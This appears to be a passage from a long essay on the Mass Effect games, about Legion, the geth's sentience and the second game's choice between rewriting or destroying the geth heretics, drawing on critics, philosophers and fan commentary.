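By the third game, the quarians have destroyed a huge structure that the geth were building to house all their programs together, and the desperate survivors accept Reaper control in exchange for greater intelligence. After Shepard breaks that control, Legion wants to keep the upgrade, which it thinks could give every geth a mind of its own. It describes the new way of thinking as beautiful. Copying the code is not enough, so Legion has to break itself up to distribute it. "I must go to them," it says. According to TV Tropes, EDI takes the "I" as a sign of full sentience.

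In the 2015 retrospective, Young praised Legion as a rare robot without "Pinocchio Syndrome", the wish to become human. The praise came three years after the sequel, but it is about the second game and fits it much better. In that game, the geth hope above all to live together in one structure, and they have refused Reaper help because they want to build their own future. Legion even tells Shepard that treating every species like one's own is racist, however kindly meant. These views are hard to reconcile with an ending in the sequel where the geth use Reaper technology to become more like people.

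The change in Legion's writers between the two games doesn't fully explain the shift, because Trick Weekes, Feketekuty's co-writer on the third game, had also wanted a mind unlike a human one.

The sequel does offer some defence. Near-extinction can change what a people wants, and Legion isn't proud of the alliance with the Reapers. When Shepard protests that the geth are better than this, Legion replies that they are not, judging by the evidence.

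The pronoun is a poor test of sentience, though. The Mass Effect Wiki notes that Legion already says "I" several times in the second game, possibly because of script errors, and TV Tropes suggests that it does so in combat to avoid confusing the squad. In the Steam discussion *Mass Effect Do Geth Have Souls?*, pjedilord (2021) asked how Tali would even know the answer. One commenter took the final "I" as a sign that Legion had developed its own consciousness, but wasn't sure that this amounted to a soul.

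A larger problem with treating the upgrade as the moment the geth gain souls is that the first geth asked its question about three centuries earlier, with no Reaper code in it. If the code supplies the soul, the correct answer then was no. Tali's answer in the peace ending makes more sense if the geth already had whatever they were asking about. BioWare seems to have come to accept this view by *Dragon Age: Inquisition* (2014), where the character Cole says, in an apparent reference to Legion, "It always had a soul, the question is the answer."

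### The line outside the games

In 2017, players discovered that Amazon's Echo speaker answered "Does this unit have a soul?" with "Keelah se'lai, my friend," Twinfinite reported. Tali translates the quarian phrase as "By the homeworld I hope to see someday." The reply is a joke for fans that avoids the question. In the game's terms, the Echo is a VI, and its reply shows how easily a machine can respond to such a question without understanding it.

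Wood's column describes watching the roboticist David Hanson present Sophia, a talking robot with a human face, at a conference in Ontario in April 2018. Hanson argued that AI was a new form of life, that keeping truly intelligent machines as captive servants could turn out badly, and that people should raise them as part of the human family. Wood found the speech terrifying, despite having embraced much the same message a month earlier while replaying Mass Effect.

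Wood suggests that experiencing such an argument in a story may differ from seeing it in action. The player also has far better evidence than Sophia's audience, which heard only a keynote speech and some jokes. By the end of the trilogy, Shepard has worked beside Legion, caught it spying, argued with it and seen the geth's own records of the war.

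## The geth heretics: rewrite them or destroy them

Legion's loyalty mission, *A House Divided*, pits it against other geth. Before the first game, a rogue Council agent called Saren approached the geth aboard the Reaper Sovereign and asked for their help. Most refused. According to the in-game encyclopedia entry reproduced in Gamicus' *Geth*, they let the others leave, who may amount to as little as 5 percent of mainstream geth society.

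According to the entry, Legion could just as well have called these geth "rebels" or "dissenters," but "heretics" implies that the geth have an orthodoxy. Young wondered whether the heretics think of themselves as the normal geth and of Legion's side as the heretics.

The heretics have adapted a Reaper virus that would make all geth agree with them. Legion asks Shepard to help stop it, and the squad boards the heretics' station, which is 15 kilometres long and has no air or windows. Once inside, Legion says the virus is finished and that, instead of destroying the station, it could alter the virus to convert the heretics. Shepard can ask several times which option Legion prefers, and each time it is undecided. When the squad passes the servers that hold the heretics' memories, Legion wonders how the two groups grew so far apart and asks, "What did we do wrong?"

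### How the virus works

Legion explains that under the virus, an equation with a result of 1.33382 would return 1.33381, and that this "changes the result of all higher processes." The Mass Effect Wiki traces the example to a flaw in Intel's Pentium chips, which made small errors in division. The two numbers differ by about 7.5 parts in a million.

A change that small could still reverse a decision. If a program acts only when a value reaches 1.333815, the altered result falls just short and the program does nothing. The error can also compound: after 100,000 successive multiplications, the result would be less than half the correct one. The infected geth would go on reasoning as before, and would presumably take the new conclusions for their own.

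The heretics sincerely believe in the Reapers' plan, and no geth yet has the rounding error in Legion's example, as a commenter called Sydney pointed out to Shamus Young. In *Spoiler Warning S4E47*, Young (2011) had made the easy mistake of reading the example as the reason the heretics left, and complained that a split over a rounding error makes the geth sound stupid. Cody211282, the reader who blamed a glitch for the heretics' choice, seems to have made the same mistake. Another commenter, krellen, recalled that Legion compares the disagreement to one side saying that 1 is less than 2 and the other saying that 2 is less than 3, both of which are true.

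Young would have preferred a dispute about values. For example, all geth might agree that organic beings will probably leave them alone, but some might refuse to live with the remaining risk, while others accept it out of respect for other species' freedom. Legion's account doesn't rule this out. Young later raised the harder problem of how programs with the same hardware, the same priorities and mostly shared experiences could come to differ at all. In the encyclopedia entry, the split means that individual programs must have more free will than anyone had suspected. Legion's own programs soon split too.

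### The vote

At the main console, the squad fights off waves of geth while Legion works. Legion then reports that 573 of its programs favour rewriting the heretics and 571 favour destroying them.

Of the 1,144 votes, 573 favor rewriting, or 50.1 percent. But Legion has 1,183 programs, so 39 are unaccounted for, and 573 is only 48.4 percent of the total. A majority of all the programs would take 592. The Mass Effect Wiki suggests that the missing 39 may be undecided or abstaining, or may be lower-level processes that take no part in such decisions. They could tip the vote either way, but even if all 39 backed rewriting, it would have only 51.7 percent, and geth are supposed to decide by consensus.

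Legion has over a thousand preferences, split almost evenly between rewriting the heretics and destroying them. RPG Site's *Should you rewrite or kill the Geth heretics* concludes, less accurately, that Legion has no preference.

Legion leaves the decision to Shepard because, it says, Shepard has fought the heretics. This makes more sense as fairness than as deference to an expert. Shepard knows how dangerous the heretics are in combat but knows far less about their minds than Legion does. The heretics did attack organic beings, however, who therefore have some claim to a say. But one human commander poorly represents everyone they attacked. Nobody consults the rest of the geth, and Young complains that Tali, whose people made the geth, has almost nothing to say even if she is present.

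Some players thought Shepard should have been able to refuse the decision. One commenter, Sydney, wanted to wait until Legion reached consensus, but another, Fnord, replied that the heretics would not leave the squad alone for that long. Being deadlocked under fire is a fair reason for Legion to ask someone else to break the tie, and its offer seems sincere, because it becomes loyal whichever option Shepard picks. Still, the arrangement spares Legion from choosing what happens to its own people. In the third game, the Geth VI that can replace Legion is confused to learn that Legion left the decision to an organic. The simplest explanation is that BioWare wanted the player to choose.

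### The case for rewriting

The argument from mercy begins with the premise that the heretics' minds, as they are now, will not survive the mission either way. This premise depends heavily on Legion's warning to Shepard that nobody can negotiate with the heretics because "they do not share your pity, remorse, or fear." Legion belongs to the other side of the dispute, and Shepard cannot check the claim. But the warning is believable because the heretics have been at war with organic beings for two years and were about to overwrite the minds of their own people.

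The second premise is that rewriting destroys less. PurePareidolia, a commenter on Young's *Spoiler Warning S4E48* (2011), pointed out that the rewritten geth keep their memories, so when they rejoin the others, all geth can study how a group of them came to follow the Reapers. Blowing them up, in this commenter's view, would help nobody, "least of all them." Another commenter would rather be brainwashed than executed. Both arguments assume that the geth who rejoin the mainstream are the same individuals who left it. If they aren't, only their memories survive the rewriting.

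Another argument appeals to reciprocity, since the heretics planned to rewrite the other geth and can hardly complain if the same is done to them. Young compares this to nuclear deterrence, in that anyone who doesn't want to risk being altered shouldn't try to alter others. The geth may be unusually good candidates for shared blame, because they decide things together. But Shepard came to the station to stop one group of geth from forcing its conclusions on another. If that is wrong enough to justify an armed raid, the heretics' guilt might excuse Shepard for rewriting them, but it doesn't make rewriting them kind.

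Psithief, another commenter, regarded the geth as a single being with some broken parts, which Shepard could fix or throw away. Daemian Lucifer replied that being on Shepard's side doesn't make Legion the sane one. Legion's comparison with the two true statements about numbers supports that reply, since it doesn't describe the heretics as broken.

### Whether the heretics would survive it

Extra Credits, a YouTube series about games, devoted its September 2010 episode *Enriching Lives* to this choice. In a passage that Young quotes, Extra Credits asks viewers to imagine losing a cherished belief, such as their father's religion, without their consent or knowledge. In this scenario, the change is so thorough that the old and new selves couldn't stand each other, and the only way to prevent it is to fight to the death.

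In *Mass Effect, Personal Identity, and Genocide*, Hamer, then a graduate student in philosophy, turns this intuition into an argument. Hamer assumes that the geth are conscious and have some right to live, since otherwise there would be no moral problem. Hamer also assumes that a person lasts only as long as their consciousness does, and that personality, beliefs and memories make up at least part of who they are. The heretics left their people and went to war over their view of organic life, so Hamer argues that this view is central to them and that removing it by force ends their lives. Hamer concludes that doing this to a whole group because of an almost religious belief is genocide.

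Hamer thinks persuading the heretics would be different from rewriting them, because people who let themselves be convinced choose who they become. Hamer also rejects any comparison between rewriting and curing an illness, because most organic beings do want the geth gone, which makes the heretics' fear of them reasonable.

Geth move between bodies, so it is hard to argue that the heretics would keep their identity because the virus leaves their hardware alone. DanMan, a commenter on Young's post, suggested that the horrific part of war for geth would be wiping out a mind and leaving the body standing. A more promising objection is that people remain recognisably themselves after drastic changes of belief, including sudden religious conversions. Whether the heretics would too depends on how much the virus changes. Legion's description favours Hamer, since it mentions all higher processes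 and not only the verdict on the Reapers.

Hamer admits, however, to preferring a forcibly changed mind to physical death, though only after saying goodbye to loved ones. That preference would make no sense if the two were equally final. Even if rewriting the heretics is genocide, blowing up their station kills the same geth and also destroys their memories. Hamer's argument undermines the idea that rewriting is merciful, but it isn't a reason to blow up the station instead.

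### What it would do to the other geth

Young gives such a reason by considering disputes after the one with the heretics. War requires so much sacrifice that people sometimes avoid it even with enemies they hate. Rewriting an opponent requires almost none, so once the geth had done it, they would have little reason not to do it again in the next serious dispute.

The side losing an argument would be the most tempted to use the virus, and bad ideas would spread because good ones had beaten them in debate. Other factions might strike first out of fear. Every use would close off some conclusions, and the geth would gradually become less intelligent. Young therefore thinks it would be better to kill the heretics, or even to go to war, than to adopt a method that would eventually ruin the whole species. Young puts the number of heretics at a few thousand.

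Readers disputed the prediction on several grounds. WILL thought the geth would develop defences. Nihil doubted that destroying the virus would achieve much, because the geth would still know enough computer science to invent it again. RejjeN replied that the virus could spread only through a storage device that Sovereign had given the heretics. If that is right, repeated use depends on whether the device survives and works more than once. Daemian Lucifer asked about this, but nobody settled it.

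By 2015, Young was less certain. Turning the virus on its makers might teach the geth never to build another, or it might break the taboo and make rewriting a normal way to settle disputes. The heretics may already have done that damage by resorting to force. The worry is still serious, because if Shepard rewrites the heretics, the first great dispute in geth history ends with one side reprogramming the other, and every geth will remember that reprogramming worked.

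### If the Reapers had corrupted them

Young's conclusion applies only if the heretics made up their own minds. If Sovereign hacked them, Young would use the virus, which would then be more like a patch that restores the geth to working order. Hamer's objection would also be much weaker, because an outsider would have implanted the belief at the centre of the heretics' identity, and their earlier selves might well have wanted it removed.

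The encyclopedia entry describes some geth choosing to follow Saren and infers that they have wills of their own, which supports the view that the heretics chose freely. Young says Legion attributes the split to Reaper influence, but influence need not mean hacking. Sovereign could have made promises or threats, and a geth that accepted a bad bargain would still have chosen it. A player who believes the Reapers tampered with the heretics has a good reason to rewrite them, but these accounts provide little evidence of tampering.

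Even then, rewriting the heretics might go too far. Legion's version of the virus makes them agree with the other geth, which is not quite the same as undoing whatever Sovereign did, because some of them might have disagreed anyway.

### Consent and the missing options

The heretics consent to neither option, and their plan to use the virus on others doesn't count as consent to having it used on them. Rewriting them also differs from the routine data sharing that leads geth to think alike. When geth share data, a program gets reasons and can hold out against them, as 571 of Legion's programs have just done. The virus would change the heretics' minds without giving them reasons, and none who objected would remain afterwards.

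Greg, another of Young's commenters, asked why the two groups don't reconnect their networks, since each should expect to convince the other. Sydney thought this would have been an interesting third option, with the result appearing in the next game, and guessed that BioWare left it out because it had no explosion. Sydney had also predicted that a reunited network would either settle the question or freeze up.

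Young saw a strong case for walking away, perhaps after showing the heretics that Shepard could have rewritten them, but the game doesn't offer that choice. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, Legion has already deleted the virus when it asks Shepard what to do next, so the immediate danger to the other geth is over. The heretics would still be at war with organic life and might build the virus again, but a player who finds both available options monstrous might reasonably take that risk.

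### The Paragon label

Rewriting the heretics earns 30 Paragon points and destroying them earns 30 Renegade points, according to GameBanshee, which found no other effect on the second game's story. Players already collecting Paragon points therefore have a reason to choose rewriting before they have considered either option.

*You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (Lange, 2014) describes conventions that help explain the scoring. Games generally treat non-violent solutions as good and subjugating people as evil. These rules conflict here because rewriting the heretics avoids an explosion but takes away their ability to disagree. BioWare apparently followed the rule about violence, though it may not have done so consistently. The *Mass Effect 2 Loyalty Mission Guide* on the Berkeley Historical Society's website lists 2 Paragon points for telling Legion that rewriting is unethical. If the guide is right,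 players can earn points for condemning the rewrite and then fifteen times as many for carrying it out.

Nyctef, a commenter on Young's post, said many players had complained that the labels were the wrong way round. He or she suggested that a crew member should ask Shepard to explain the decision, and that the points should depend on the answer. Fnord noted that the final choice in Mordin's loyalty mission already works much like this. Daemian Lucifer objected that the change would mean more work for writers, programmers and actors, though others thought a few extra lines would be enough. The change would address Young's complaint that the points ignore motives, since a player might destroy the heretics out of respect for their convictions or because he or she sees them as only machines.

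Young called the question "much too nuanced for so crude a tool" but thought that leaving the points out would have felt wrong in a game that awards them everywhere else. Phillip Lobo's 2010 review *You Talk Too Much*, in Open Letters Monthly, makes a similar criticism of the storyline about Mordin, who helped sterilise most of a species. Lobo was unhappy with both the Paragon and the Renegade response, but considered it high praise to say that a game could raise questions its own system can't resolve.

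### Consequences in the third game

*Mass Effect 3* measures Shepard's allies in war assets, points that count towards the final battle. If Shepard wins the geth's support, their fleet is worth 450 points if Shepard rewrote the heretics and 150 if Shepard destroyed them, according to the Mass Effect Wiki. Rewriting the heretics also takes 50 points from each of three quarian assets, while destroying them adds 50 to each, so the quarians' total changes by the same 300 points in the opposite direction.

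A player who makes peace and recruits both peoples therefore gets the same total either way. If the player recruits only one, the earlier choice makes a difference of 300 points. Rewriting the heretics helps if the ally is the geth, and destroying them helps if it is the quarians. Someone playing the second game for the first time could not know which would apply.

Neither option prevents the war in which the quarians attack and the geth turn to the Reapers. Destroying the heretics makes peace easier to reach, though it isn't essential. Rewriting them earns Paragon points but makes the most Paragon outcome somewhat harder to get. This is more a result of how the sequel scores earlier choices than an argument about the heretics, since a right decision can still have inconvenient consequences.

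### How players chose

BioWare does not appear to have published how many players picked each option. Game Freaks 365's *these are the stats about mass effect legendary edition* reports the figures the studio released in 2021, which cover choices such as Tali's trial and punching a reporter, but not the heretics. A fan poll with 5,806 responses, *Mass Effect Decision Survey! Your first playthrough!*, includes the question "Did you rewrite the Heretics?", but its public page shows no results.

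Figures on Paragon play give only a rough idea of how many players rewrote the heretics. PC Gamer's *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers* reports that nearly 65 percent of players preferred Paragon outcomes in the third game, well below the 92 percent that Winter cites. In Lange's self-selected survey of 1,067 players, 63 percent of those who replayed games said they were good the first time through. If players simply followed the Paragon label, most of them rewrote the heretics. But they had more reason to distrust the label here than in any other choice, and experienced players had another reason to ignore it, because blowing up the station improved their chances of making peace between the geth and the quarians. Kotaku Australia reports that 80 percent made peace in the 2021 figures, whereas nearly two-thirds had sided with one or the other in 2013. Some of those who made peace may have blown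 up the station to help bring it about.
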